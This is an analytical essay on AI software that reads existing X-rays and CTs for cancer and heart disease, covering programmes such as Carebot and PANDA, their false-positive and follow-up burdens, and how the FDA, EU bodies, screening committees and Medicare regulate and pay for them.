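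At nine Czech hospitals in the first half of 2025, doctors had much work to do between an AI flag and a diagnosis. An abstract in ESR's *Research Presentation Session*, from the European Society of Radiology's congress, reports that the software flagged 16,030 of 96,459 X-rays as abnormal, or one in six. A panel of hospital and Carebot radiologists narrowed these to 837. Doctors sent 211 of those patients for immediate tests and found 54 previously unknown cancers. Another 70 patients had cancer already known to their doctors, and 20 went into long-term surveillance with repeat scans. A third of the 837 cases were still unresolved when the hospitals reported.

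The software raised almost 300 flags for each new cancer, and the panel rejected 95% of them. The panel, much more than the software, kept false positives from reaching patients. A hospital that bought the program without paying for a panel would have had to handle about ten flags a day.

The programme's biggest weakness as evidence is its lack of a comparison group. Radiologists at these hospitals would have read the X-rays anyway and spotted some of the 209 cancers, but we can't tell how many from the published counts. Daniel Kvak, who presented the results, is Carebot's chief technology officer. Carebot and the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb supported the Czech part. The software has spread without a controlled trial. Brejlová's *Česká AI hledající rakovinu je ve stovkách nemocnic* reported in July 2026 that hundreds of hospitals had it and that Carebot had raised another €1.5 million.

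The programme reached people whom lung screening leaves out. Of 189 patients with a new cancer and enough data, 86 (45.5%) were younger than 55 or older than 75, the age limits for Czech lung screening. Kvak presents this as an advantage, and for the younger patients it probably is. But lung cancer is much more common in old age, so most of the 86 were probably over 75, when overdiagnosis is more likely and surgery is riskier.

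Cipriano also reports that 44.1% of the newly diagnosed lung cancers had not yet spread to distant organs, compared with 29.3% among patients whose cancer doctors already knew about or had treated. Even with the software, more than half of the new patients had stage IV disease. The comparison with known cancers is weak evidence about early detection, because a known cancer has had more time to spread. A better comparison would be with new cancers at similar hospitals without the software.

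The American PLCO trial, which also tested PSA screening, offered people yearly chest X-rays, and these did not reduce deaths from lung cancer. Software may pick up smaller tumours than the trial's radiologists did, but nobody has shown that this changes the result.

### Coronary calcium in veterans

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has millions of ordinary chest CTs in its hospital archives but fewer than 50,000 dedicated heart scans for calcium. Hagopian, Strebel and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Opportunistic Coronary Calcium Screening*, used data from 98 VA medical centres to build a program that scores calcium on the ordinary scans. A cardiologist marked the calcium by hand on 446 scans to train the program.

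The program was tested on 795 patients who had had both kinds of scan within a year. It agreed with the dedicated scan 89.4% of the time on whether there was any calcium, and 87.3% of the time on whether the score was at least 100, a level at which doctors often consider a statin.

They then ran it on lung screening CTs from 8,052 veterans, and 3,091 of them (38.4%) had a high score, above 400. Of the 3,007 high scorers still alive at the end of the study, 920 were not taking a drug to lower their cholesterol, about one in nine of everyone scanned. The other 2,087 were already on treatment, so a notice would have given their doctors little new to act on.

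Four cardiologists reviewed the marked images from 531 of the high scorers and judged that 527 had enough calcium to justify a cholesterol-lowering drug. They judged from the images alone, so they could not know who had already stopped taking a statin or refused one. Over the next 11 months, 2.7% of high scorers died, compared with 0.8% of people with no calcium, though Hagopian and colleagues did not adjust that comparison for age.

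Among the high scorers, 2.5% of those who had ever been prescribed a cholesterol drug died within 11 months, compared with 4.5% of those who hadn't. The difference could be due to chance. Statins take years to prevent many deaths, so if the difference is real, it is more likely because doctors didn't prescribe them to people who were already very ill.

These results come from a simulation on stored scans, and no veteran's doctor received a score. In the NOTIFY-1 trial, about half of the notified patients got a statin. At that rate, about 470 of the 920 might start one. All 920 would need to talk with a doctor, and a health system with millions of stored scans could need hundreds of thousands of these conversations.

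Women made up 5.9% of the training patients, but Hagopian and colleagues say the program performed well in both sexes. Mass General Brigham's *AI Detects Hidden Heart Disease*, a press release on the published version of the study, lists the all-veteran population as a limitation and says the team hopes to study the general population.

National guidelines suggest considering a calcium scan for people whose ten-year risk is borderline or intermediate, according to the American Heart Association's *Opportunistic Detection of Coronary Artery Calcium on Non-Cardiac Chest Computed Tomography* (2025). A program that runs on every chest CT also scores people at very low risk and people whose risk is so high that they should be on a statin whatever their score.

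### Pancreatic cancer on plain CT

About one in ten people with pancreatic cancer survives for five years, mostly because the disease rarely causes symptoms until it has spread. PANDA, a model from Alibaba's research arm, Damo Academy, is designed to detect it on CT scans taken without injected dye. These scans show the pancreas so faintly that radiologists had not thought them useful for finding the cancer.

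Wang's January 2026 New York Times article, *AI technology PANDA is helping doctors find deadly tumours in China*, explains how engineers trained a model to find pancreatic tumours on plain CT scans, where people struggle to see them. A radiologist marked the tumours on dye-enhanced CTs of more than 2,000 patients, and the engineers mapped those marks onto plain scans of the same patients. On a test set of more than 20,000 plain scans, the model identified 93% of the people with pancreatic lesions.

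A Ningbo University hospital in eastern China began running PANDA in November 2024 on chest and abdominal CTs ordered for other reasons. 凤凰网's *AI对付癌症，已经快进到"看脸"了* (2026) describes a 65-year-old man who came in with three days of dizziness. His ultrasound and CT showed nothing obvious, but PANDA marked a spot about 1.5 centimetres wide on his pancreas. A CT with dye pointed to cancer, and surgeons removed it. Nobody would have examined his pancreas otherwise, since he came in with dizziness rather than abdominal pain, the usual warning sign.

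By the time of Wang's article, the software had read more than 180,000 scans and raised about 1,400 alerts. Doctors decided about 300 of these needed follow-up and found about two dozen pancreatic cancers, 14 of them at an early stage. There were roughly 58 alerts and 12 follow-ups for each cancer found.

The hospital's false-alarm rate is higher than the published accuracy suggests. 夏 (2026), in *AI医生的“全科时代”来了*, a Hangzhou newspaper report, gives the model's specificity as 99.9%, which would mean about 180 false positives in 180,000 scans. The hospital had nearly 1,400 alerts that did not lead to a cancer diagnosis. Some of them were for real disease, since the hospital's pancreatic surgeon, Zhu Kelei, told Wang that the software sometimes highlights pancreatitis. But these alerts take as much of a doctor's time as any other.

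Ajit Goenka, a radiologist at the Mayo Clinic, warned that hundreds of people in Ningbo may have feared they had pancreatic cancer and had needless, sometimes invasive tests. Doctors reviewed the scans before calling anyone, so the roughly 1,100 alerts they dismissed probably frightened nobody. That leaves about 275 people who needed follow-up and did not have pancreatic cancer, which fits Goenka's "hundreds". It is not clear how many of them had an invasive test. Diane Simeone, a pancreatic surgeon in San Diego, questioned how much the software helps experienced specialists, because some of the tumours in the original study should have been obvious to them.

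By early August 2026, according to 夏, the system had read more than 240,000 scans and found 84 pancreatic cancers, 43 of them early, and 38 patients had had surgery intended to cure. If this count and the earlier one are both right and measure the same thing, the first 180,000 scans led to about 24 cancers and the next 60,000 to about 60, a rate more than seven times as high. Some of the increase may come from patients who were flagged earlier but diagnosed later. It seems more likely, though, that the newer total includes cancers that doctors already suspected or would have found without the software. The newer count doesn't include the number of alerts or recalls, so it doesn't show whether false alarms have become rarer.

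| Programme | Scans read | Software flags | Kept after human review | New cancers | Kept per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carebot, 41 hospitals | 494,688 | – | 4,288 | 209 | 21 |
| Carebot, first six months at nine Czech hospitals | 96,459 | 16,030 | 837 | 54 | 16 |
| PANDA in Ningbo, to January 2026 | 180,000 | 1,400 | 300 | About 24 | 12 |
| PANDA in Ningbo, to August 2026 | 240,000 | – | – | 84 | – |

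Xia also cites a clinical trial in Shanghai in which 90% of patients whose cancer was found by screening were alive a year after diagnosis, compared with 49% of the control group. Survival counted from diagnosis is misleading here. If software finds a tumour a year before it would have caused symptoms, the patient lives a year longer after diagnosis even if treatment has no effect. Comparing pancreatic cancer deaths among everyone screened with those among everyone not screened would avoid this problem.

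Better figures on recalls may come from a study of a newer version, PANDA Pro. According to a registry entry on TrialX, a hospital in Zhejiang province will enrol patients scanned between November 2025 and August 2027. It will recall patients whom the software flags but whose radiology report mentions no pancreatic lesion, and patients with a reported lesion that nobody followed up.

### Who already has scans

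A program that reads existing scans can only reach people who have scans. In Ningbo that includes many healthy people, because a plain CT costs about $25 there before insurance and annual check-ups in China often include one. In Central Europe it included anyone with a chest X-ray, such as a person with an injury. Both programs mostly miss people who rarely see a doctor.

AI scan reading can widen or narrow the gaps between groups, depending on how often each group is scanned, how much undetected disease it has, and how many of its flagged members complete follow-up. In a hypothetical example, a city and a rural district each have 100,000 people, and the software catches 90% of the cancers in the scans it reads in both places. In the city, 2 in 1,000 residents have an undetected cancer, 20,000 residents are scanned in a year, and 90% of those flagged complete follow-up, so the software leads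 to 32 diagnoses out of 200 cancers. In the rural district, 3 in 1,000 have an undetected cancer, but only 10,000 are scanned and 70% of those flagged complete follow-up. The software leads to 19 diagnoses out of 300 cancers there, fewer than in the city even though the district has more cancer.

The evidence on age, such as Carebot's 45.5%, is reasonably direct, and so is some of the evidence on smoking. Lung screening programmes usually require a long history of smoking, but X-ray software has no such rule. Cost and limited access also keep CT screening rare in most of the world. *Real world validation of artificial intelligence defined lung nodule malignancy score* describes the CREATE study, which enrolled 713 people over 35 in Egypt, India, Indonesia, Mexico and Turkey who had a lung nodule on an X-ray. In a press release, *AI Uncovers Lung Cancer Risk in Younger, Non-Smoking Individuals,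 CREATE Study Finds* (2025), the software's maker, Qure.ai, says the software helped to find early cancers in people who had never smoked or were too young for screening. Qure.ai ran the study with AstraZeneca, which sells lung cancer drugs. The software rated 70% of the nodules high-risk, which left most of these patients in line for further tests.

There is much less evidence on income, race and rural residence. Software that reads scans would inherit any bias in who gets scanned, such as the underscanning of Black patients for lung clots that Abaluck and colleagues found. Mousa adds in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that the images used to train such software tend to include fewer women, children and people from ethnic minorities, which generally makes the software less accurate for them.

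Cancer of the oesophagus, the tube between the throat and the stomach, offers the strongest case that reading existing scans could narrow a gap in access. In China it is much more common in the countryside than in cities, and 申 notes in *不插管的食管癌筛查，达摩院从一张肺部CT开始* that the areas with the most cases often have the fewest doctors who can do an endoscopy (an examination with a camera on a flexible tube). Wang Qifeng, a radiotherapist in Sichuan, described a patient who could no longer swallow food. A chest CT taken for pneumonia two years earlier had already shown a thickened oesophagus, but the radiologist had looked only at the lungs. Damo Academy's EAGLE model checks chest CTs for signs of oesophageal cancer. PANDA is also on trial at a clinic in rural Yunnan, according to Wang.

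In these areas, software could stand in for absent specialists, but a patient with a positive result still needs an endoscopy and may have to travel for it. The ACCESS trial of eye examinations had the same difficulty with follow-up.

### Longer waits for everyone else

When software flags people, they join the same queues for CT, endoscopy and biopsy as patients whose doctors already suspect cancer. The best evidence on how this affects those queues comes from a test that doesn't read scans.

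Galleri is a blood test for DNA fragments shed by many kinds of tumour. The NHS-Galleri trial enrolled 142,942 people without symptoms and randomly assigned them to three years of usual screening, with or without a yearly Galleri test. The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint* reports that adding Galleri did not significantly reduce the number of cancers found at stage III or IV, the trial's main aim, although the results suggest fewer at stage IV. Anyone with a positive result went to ordinary NHS hospitals for tests to confirm or rule out cancer.

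Mann, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues (2026), in *Cancer Diagnostic Delay Rates Associated With a Population-Based Screening Trial*, asked whether this slowed diagnosis for everyone else. Eight of England's 21 cancer regions hosted the trial. They compared the change in delay rates in those eight regions with the change in the other 13, from six months before the trial began to three years after. This method removes lasting differences between regions and any trend that affects the whole country equally. They counted a diagnosis as delayed if a patient referred for suspected cancer waited more than 28 days for a diagnosis or the all-clear. Their main analysis covered 1,875,236 referrals for suspected lung, head and neck, and upper digestive cancers.

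In the first six months of the trial, delays rose from 28.6% to 29.6% in the host regions and fell from 28.9% to 26.3% elsewhere. After adjustment, the gap was 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.0). It widened to 4.8 points in the next six months and was no longer statistically significant after that.

Most of the measured effect therefore comes from improvement in the other regions, which the host regions didn't share. Mann and colleagues must assume that the host regions would have improved too without the trial. That may not be true, because the trial's organisers chose those regions deliberately, partly for their high rates of late-stage cancer. The 28-day standard also came into force across England in October 2021, as the trial was starting, and COVID-19 was still disrupting hospitals, perhaps more in some regions than others. Delays did not clearly increase for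 breast, skin and bowel cancer, for which doctors refer the most patients.

Another reason for caution is that positive Galleri results alone can't account for an increase in referrals this large. Referrals in the host regions rose by 23.8 per 100,000 people more than elsewhere, which is nearly 5,000 extra referrals in six months if those regions have about 20 million residents. But only about 71,000 people were in the group offered the test, and if one test in 100 was positive, the whole first round would have produced about 700 positives. Publicity about the trial may have sent more worried people to their doctors, or the trial may have taken up staff time. The estimate is also very imprecise, and the bottom of its range, 0.9 per 100,000, would fit the number of positives.

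A small increase in demand can cause long waits if a service is almost full. In the simplest model of a queue, where arrivals and the time each patient takes both vary at random, a clinic working at 95% of its capacity has on average 19 patients waiting or being seen. If demand rises by about 2%, the clinic reaches 97% of capacity and the average rises to 32, roughly 70% more. The delays may have faded partly because a modest increase in staff or equipment would have shortened the queue just as sharply. A first round of testing also finds more cancers than later rounds, as happened with PSA.

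Mann and colleagues call the increase modest and think it unlikely to have changed the trial's main findings much. Sumant Ranji, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, sees the study as a warning about AI. He argues in *AI might get you a quicker diagnosis* that CT scanners and specialists are a fixed resource, so new positives make everyone wait longer. Most of those waiting do not have cancer, since more than 90% of UK referrals for suspected cancer turn out negative. Ranji acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether AI leads doctors to order more tests. Some direct evidence of strain comes from one hospital in Ningbo, where Zhu told Wang that there are not enough staff to contact all the patients who need follow-up.

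Software can also shorten a queue if it replaces other tests. 申 describes a simulation in Suining, in Sichuan, in which people at high risk of oesophageal cancer had a plain CT first and only those flagged by the AI model EAGLE went on to endoscopy. Doctors would have done 19 endoscopies for each malignant growth they found, instead of 59. On routine hospital scans, the same model would add to the queue. Its specificity there is 99.2%, or eight false positives per 1,000 people without the disease. China takes more than 100 million plain CTs a year, and if EAGLE read 100 million of them, it would wrongly flag about 800,000 people. That is under 3% of the 30 million upper endoscopies that Chinese hospitals do each year, so the extra work may be manageable nationally, but it would be much harder to absorb in the rural areas where endoscopists are scarce. Each false positive may cost a patient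 more than 1,000 yuan, about $140.

### Is scanning still growing?

How much spare capacity hospitals have depends partly on whether people are having more scans. David Cutler, who studied the spread of angioplasty with Huckman, thinks American imaging has slowed. In an April 2026 editorial, summarised in Radiology Business' *Harvard economist claims imaging volumes are falling, blunting need for more radiologists*, he and Lev Klarnet cite a study that found imaging use stable or falling between 2010 and 2016. They argue that this has helped the United States avoid a shortage of radiologists. The possible causes they list include doctors' awareness of the harms of needless scans, lower payments, and insurers requiring approval in advance.

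Radiology Business contrasts them with several studies. One found that emergency departments' use of CT had risen substantially since 2013. A second estimated that radiology caseloads had grown 31% since 2018, and a third estimated that spending on radiology rose almost 36% between 2010 and 2021.

Much of this disagreement arises because the evidence covers different periods. Cutler and Klarnet's data on use end in 2016, before most of the growth that radiologists describe. In the health systems that Smith-Bindman and colleagues followed to 2016, growth also slowed after the mid-2000s, though CT and MRI use did not fall. The spending figure is the weakest argument against Cutler and Klarnet. Prices in general rose by about a quarter over the same years, so if the figure was not adjusted for inflation, inflation may explain most of the increase. An ageing population can also raise the total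 number of scans even if doctors order them no more readily than before.

Longer waits for scans to be interpreted suggest that radiologists are struggling to keep up. AuntMinnie's *Imaging exam interpretation times show sharp increase* describes a study by Eric Christensen and colleagues of 2.6 million scans of Medicare patients outside hospital wards. The average wait between a scan and its interpretation rose from 0.09 days in 2014 to 0.19 days in 2023, with the steepest increase after 2021. It rose by 318% for CT and 256% for MRI. Medicare bills record dates, not hours, so the average probably means that radiologists still read most scans on the same day but leave a growing minority until a later day. Patients in more disadvantaged communities generally waited longer.

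Christensen's team concludes that the radiology workforce has reached its limit, which seems to conflict with Cutler and Klarnet's claim that falling use has prevented a shortage. That claim may have been true in 2016, but longer waits after 2021 suggest it no longer is.

### Does faster reading bring more scans?

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal, because people would find more uses for cheaper power. Mousa applies the same argument to radiology. When software makes reading a scan quicker, doctors get results sooner and have less reason to hold back, so they order more scans. Radiologists could end up with more work.

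Mousa's main evidence comes from the switch from film to digital images in the early 2000s. At Vancouver General Hospital, output per radiologist rose 27% for X-rays and 98% for CT within a year. For patients who had gone home, digital departments reported emergency X-rays in 38 hours instead of 76. Between 2000 and 2008, imaging per insured American rose 60%, mostly from more imaging per doctor's visit. Whole-body CT for accident victims, once reserved for exceptional cases, became common.

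The history fits the argument but doesn't prove it. CT and MRI were already growing fast in the late 1990s, before most hospitals went digital. Scanners were also getting faster, and doctors were finding new uses for them, such as looking for clots in the lungs. Growth slowed from the mid-2000s, even though digital images were still just as fast to read.

No one has yet linked the recent growth in scanning to AI. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48% of radiologists used AI at all, often on only a small share of their scans. Christensen's figures are also evidence against AI having caused the growth up to 2023. The Jevons argument requires doctors who order scans to get results sooner, but over that decade they got them later. That may change as the software improves. In the MASAI trial, radiologists using AI did 44% less reading, and a hospital could use the time saved to clear its backlog,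 scan more people or employ fewer radiologists.

Software can also lead to more tests by flagging more findings, even if it doesn't make anyone faster. Mousa describes a study of 43 American clinics between 1998 and 2002. The seven that adopted older mammogram software did 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. This is better evidence than the history of digital film because it compares clinics with and without the software over the same years, though the software was far weaker than today's.

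Newer programs add few tests each. In Ningbo, doctors decided that about 1.7 scans per 1,000 needed follow-up, and the Czech hospitals sent 2.2 patients per 1,000 X-rays for immediate tests. Rates this low could not explain a 31% rise in caseloads, but the tests add up as programs multiply. According to 凤凰网, Damo Academy aims to use a single plain CT to check for cancers of the pancreas, liver, oesophagus, stomach and bowel, along with emergencies such as a torn aorta. Ten programs that each sent 2 people in 1,000 for more tests would together send about 2% of everyone scanned, and most of those people would need a CT with dye, an endoscopy or a biopsy.

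## What regulators and payers check before an AI test spreads

Device regulators judge each of those programs separately and decide whether a company may sell it. Insurers and health services decide whether to pay for it. Expert committees advise on screening healthy people, but they usually play no part when a hospital adds software to scans its doctors have already ordered.

### Clearance by similarity to an older device

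Most AI image readers reach the American market through a process called a 510(k). The company has to show the FDA that its product is as safe and effective as a device already legally on sale, according to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification*. The older device may have reached the market the same way, so a chain of comparisons can run through many products without anyone having tested whether patients benefit.

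iCAC, a program from the Californian company Bunkerhill, is a typical case. It estimates coronary calcium on ordinary chest CTs taken without dye. FDA (2023) cleared it as equivalent to a program by Zebra Medical that does the same job but sorts patients into three groups by calcium score instead of four. Bunkerhill tested iCAC on 762 pairs of scans from nine sites, each pair made up of an ordinary chest CT and a CT timed to the heartbeat.

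To pass, the software had to put at least 73% of patients in the correct group, and at least 65% of the patients it placed in each group had to belong there. It put 79.7% in the correct group, and the share who belonged ranged from 68.1% to 90.1% across groups. One boundary between groups is a score of 100, so a misplaced patient may get the wrong advice about statins.

The FDA cleared Bunkerhill's calcium-scoring software without requiring evidence that anyone took a statin, avoided a heart attack or was spared another test. The clearance covers patients aged 30 and over who have a suitable scan in routine care, and it sets no limit on how many of them a hospital may test. In its summary, the company describes the purpose as making use of the many chest CTs that people already have. A doctor has to review the result before anyone acts on it. Companies must report injuries and malfunctions,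 but if a correct calcium score leads to a needless catheterisation, that is not a malfunction, and the FDA will probably never learn of it.

There is a sensible argument for checking only an AI test's accuracy, especially when it replaces an existing test. Researchers have known for decades that coronary calcium predicts heart attacks, and a company with a new way of measuring it shouldn't have to prove that again. Outcome trials also take years, and the company would have replaced the software several times before one finished. The argument is weaker when the test is used on more people, because the harm then depends on who gets measured, and a study of 762 paired scans didn't measure that. Doctors may also use a device outside its approved purpose, as they did when they gave healthy men the PSA test.

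The FDA has extra rules for software that looks for tumours, but they did not apply to iCAC because the agency classed it as a kind of CT system. The rule for software that characterises suspicious lesions, reproduced on eCFR, requires the company to test whether the software improves how well people read the images. The rule for software that only marks suspicious spots, reproduced on FindLaw, allows standalone tests, side-by-side comparisons or a reader study, as applicable. In a reader study, radiologists interpret the same images with and without the software, usually from a collection with far more cancers than they would see in practice. Such a study can show that radiologists find more cancers with the software, but not how many of those cancers were clinically important.

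FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) moved detection software for mammograms, breast ultrasound, lung X-rays and dental X-rays out of the strictest class of devices and into the 510(k) system. One commenter recommended that FDA require companies to collect data after sale where necessary and compare it with the results they had submitted beforehand (FDA 2020). The special controls FDA adopted cover testing before sale and labelling, but do not include this requirement.

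### The FDA's position in 2026

Some companies want less review. In October 2025 the Australian company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt several types of radiology software from the 510(k) process under certain conditions. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemption From Premarket Notification* (2025) opened the request to public comment. The radiologists' society RSNA acknowledged that the petition identified real problems but called the exemption inadequate and potentially harmful. The FDA received more than 45 comments before the February deadline, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, and denied the request on 1 April 2026.

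Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* summarises the FDA's reasons. The agency had looked at every clearance over several years under one product code for this kind of software. It had put all of the applications on hold at some point, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of the applications came from companies that already had a similar product on the market.

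The petition had also argued that radiologists would notice if a program's performance changed. The FDA disagreed, because when software marks a spot on a screening mammogram, a doctor often can't tell whether the mark is right without a biopsy. The same reasoning counts against relying on radiologists to notice that a program finds too much harmless disease, since even a biopsy can't show whether the disease is harmless.

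The refusal kept the existing system in place but did not slow clearances much. Carey counts at least 255 radiology AI devices cleared through the 510(k) route in 2025, or about five a week. The FDA's guidance on what companies should submit for AI devices, and how they should manage them after sale, has been a draft since January 2025. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing it is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. For devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images, the FDA had issued only a discussion paper as of August (FDA, 2026).

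Single scans have started to yield more findings. *FDA Clears Chest CT AI Software* (Hall, 2026) reports that Qure.ai announced clearances for two chest CT programs on 30 November 2026. One detects and characterises lung nodules. The other scores coronary calcium and sorts patients into four risk groups, and it can use routine chest CTs taken for other reasons (Pennic, 2026, *Qure.ai Adds Two FDA 510(k) Clearances (qCT Lung and qCT CAC)*). Innolitics' *Bunkerhill Contrast CAC* describes a Bunkerhill program that measures calcium on chest CTs taken with dye, scans that iCAC could not use.

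Another product, AI-CVD, makes ten kinds of measurement from one scan, including calcium in the arteries and heart valves, the size of the heart's chambers and the fat around the heart. DAIC (2026) lists heart failure, stroke, osteoporosis and diabetes among the conditions the product might lead doctors to investigate. If each of the ten measurements wrongly flagged 5% of healthy people and the errors were independent, about 40% of healthy people would have at least one false flag. The real share would be lower, because the same people tend to have several unusual measurements, but a regulator that checks the accuracy of each measurement separately won't see the combined rate.

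### European rules

In the European Union, private organisations called notified bodies, which governments appoint and supervise, check most diagnostic software, as there is no equivalent of the FDA for devices. Under the Medical Device Regulation, in force for new products since 2021, a company has to submit a clinical evaluation and keep collecting evidence after its product goes on sale, which is more than the FDA usually requires for a cleared program. The company also has to show a clinical benefit, but the regulation's definition includes outcomes related to diagnosis, so evidence of accurate detection can be enough.

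The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include medical software that needs a notified body's approval. Companies will have to manage risks, use suitable training data, keep records of what the system does and make sure people can oversee it. These duties were due to begin for medical devices in August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, has postponed them to August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

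European radiation law comes closer to controlling who gets tested. Under a 2013 directive, a CT or X-ray of someone without symptoms has to be part of a screening programme, or a doctor has to justify it for that person in writing. But the directive governs exposure to radiation, so a hospital needs no such justification to run new software on an old scan.

### Why screening committees rarely see these readings

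The USPSTF and the UK National Screening Committee ask instead whether offering a test to a defined group of healthy people does more good than harm. The UK committee's criteria call for evidence from good randomised trials that a programme reduces deaths or illness, and for enough staff and equipment to be in place before it starts to handle the follow-up. Few of the AI tests described so far could meet either condition.

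Screening committees seldom review software that reads existing scans because nobody proposes it as a screening programme, with an age range, an interval between tests and a list of people to invite. When a hospital buys software for its chest CTs, the people tested are those who already needed a chest CT, and the reading counts as part of their ordinary care. The software company has little reason to ask for a committee's opinion, since it can sell the product without one and the opinion might be unfavourable.

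The committees have, however, judged dedicated screening for some of the same diseases. In 2018 the USPSTF found too little evidence to say whether adding coronary calcium to the usual heart-risk scores helps people without symptoms. In 2019 it advised against screening people without symptoms for pancreatic cancer, and in 2022 it found insufficient evidence on using ECGs to screen for atrial fibrillation. An American hospital with suitable software could nevertheless look for all three in the scans and ECGs it already has. The USPSTF's conclusions may not apply to this use, because reading an existing scan costs less than a dedicated test and newer software may find pancreatic tumours earlier. But the biopsies and operations that follow are the same, and the USPSTF would have to review the evidence again to say whether the balance of benefits and harms has changed.

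Software that joins an existing screening programme gets much closer attention. The UK committee commissioned a review of AI for reading screening mammograms, which Freeman and colleagues published in 2021. In the larger studies, 34 of 36 AI systems were less accurate than a single radiologist, and the reviewers judged the evidence too weak to support using any of them. The British government has since backed a trial of newer systems in about 700,000 women. A British hospital would not have to wait for such a trial before running a new cancer detector on CTs taken for coughs.

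### Medicare's fee for reading calcium

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, created a billing code, G0680, in its *Hospital Outpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026). The code is for software that measures calcium in the coronary arteries and the aortic valve, the heart's main outlet, on a chest CT. Calcium can stiffen and narrow the valve. The code took effect on 1 April 2026, for hospital outpatients only.

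The payment is $15.50, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Health systems are exploring AI-powered cardiac risk screening*. Bunkerhill applied for the code in June 2025 and supported its case with NOTIFY-1, in which many more of the notified patients got a statin than those who weren't notified. But the fee covers only the reading and the report, not the notices sent to patients and their doctors in NOTIFY-1.

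According to the CMS notice, assigning a code and a rate does not imply Medicare coverage. The regional contractors that process Medicare's claims decide whether a service is reasonable and necessary for the patient's condition. Medicare generally doesn't pay to screen people without symptoms unless Congress or a special rule for preventive services allows it. A contractor could therefore pay for the reading for a patient with heart trouble but not for a 66-year-old with pneumonia.

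Companies have described the code quite differently. Jonathan Govette, whose company Oatmeal Health sells AI for lung cancer screening, wrote that every chest CT for pneumonia or an injury now becomes a heart-risk assessment. Sean Bennett of Bunkerhill gave an account closer to the notice, telling Fierce Healthcare that the code covers costs for a subset of patients and is not "blanket approval" for broad screening.

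Coreline Soft, a South Korean company that sells a competing calcium program, told hospitals in *CMS Just Created a Reimbursement Code for AI-Based CAC Analysis* (2026) that the code matters less for its fee than for the services that follow. The company said the $15.50 analysis finds high-risk patients "who then enter workflows reimbursed at materially higher rates". It named two of these, a coronary CT and an AI analysis of the plaque (fatty and calcified deposits) the CT shows.

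| Medicare code | Service | Approximate hospital payment |
|---|---|---|
| G0680 | Software measures calcium on a chest CT | $15.50 |
| 75574 | Coronary CT with injected dye | $357 |
| 75577 | Software analyses plaque on the coronary CT | $950 |

The plaque analysis has had a permanent billing code since January 2026. Medicare pays $950.50 for it in hospitals and more than $1,000 in doctors' offices and imaging centres, according to AuntMinnie's *CMS finalizes Medicare reimbursement for Caristo's coronary plaque analysis*. The hospital fee is about 61 times the fee for the calcium reading, although both are for software that analyses an existing scan.

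Nishith Khandwala, Bunkerhill's chief executive, gave Fierce Healthcare the example of a health system that runs the software on 100,000 scans and finds 9,000 patients at risk. If Medicare paid for every reading, the system would receive $1.55 million. A coronary CT and a plaque analysis together pay about $1,300, so the system would receive another $1.55 million if about 1,200 of the flagged patients, or 13%, had both. In NOTIFY-1, about 15% of notified patients had some test for artery disease within six months, though AI INFORM found no increase in heart imaging.

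Coverage rules limit the most profitable version of this path. AuntMinnie's *SCCT applauds local coverage determinations for AI-CPA* reports that in 2024 four of Medicare's seven regional contractors set conditions for plaque analysis under its earlier codes. They cover patients with acute or stable chest pain who are eligible for a coronary CT. A person who feels well and whose calcium was found by chance would not clearly qualify. But chest discomfort is common, and a doctor who has just seen a high calcium score will ask about it. The Society of Cardiovascular Computed Tomography, whose members advised on the policies, expects plaque analysis to reduce unnecessary invasive procedures. The blood-flow software did prevent some of these, but in PRECISE it also led to more stents.

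### The precedent of computer-aided mammography

Medicare has paid for image-reading software before. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marked spots on mammograms that might be cancer. Radiologists were supposed to read the images on their own first, then reconsider after seeing the marks. The FDA approved the first such program in 1998, under a stricter procedure than the 510(k).

The case for the software was reasonable, because radiologists miss cancers that are visible in hindsight. Warren Burhenne and colleagues (2000) reviewed earlier mammograms of women who had since developed breast cancer and found 115 that a panel agreed should have led to a recall. The software had marked the cancer on 89 of them. But the radiologist also had to recognise the right mark among the wrong ones. Early versions put roughly two false marks on the average healthy woman's images, and about 5 women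 in 1,000 had cancer, so there were about 400 false marks for each woman with cancer.

Medicare began paying extra for CAD in the early 2000s, before any large study of its use in ordinary clinics. By 2008 radiologists used it on about three-quarters of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. By 2016 more than 92% of American imaging facilities had it, according to UCLA Health.

The first large study, by Fenton and colleagues (2007), appeared nine years after approval. It was the 43-clinic comparison in which adopters did more biopsies without finding more cancer. The share of healthy women correctly cleared also fell from 90.2% to 87.2% in the adopting clinics, which meant 30 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women. Supporters could answer that radiologists were still learning to use the marks and that the clinics used film, which digital images were replacing.

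Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with computer-aided detection (CAD) and 129,807 read without it, by 271 radiologists between 2003 and 2009. The radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without it. They correctly cleared 91.6% of healthy women with CAD and 91.4% without it. They found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way, but more of the cancers found with CAD were in situ. Radiologists who worked both ways caught a smaller share of cancers when they used CAD, perhaps because an unmarked image reassured them.

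A British trial had a better result because it used the software to replace a reader. British screening normally has two people read each mammogram. Gilbert and colleagues (2008) compared two readers with one reader plus CAD on the same 28,204 women. Two readers found 87.7% of the cancers and recalled 3.4% of the women, while one reader with CAD found 87.2% and recalled 3.9%. In the United States, where one radiologist usually reads a mammogram, the software was added to that reading and Medicare paid extra for it.

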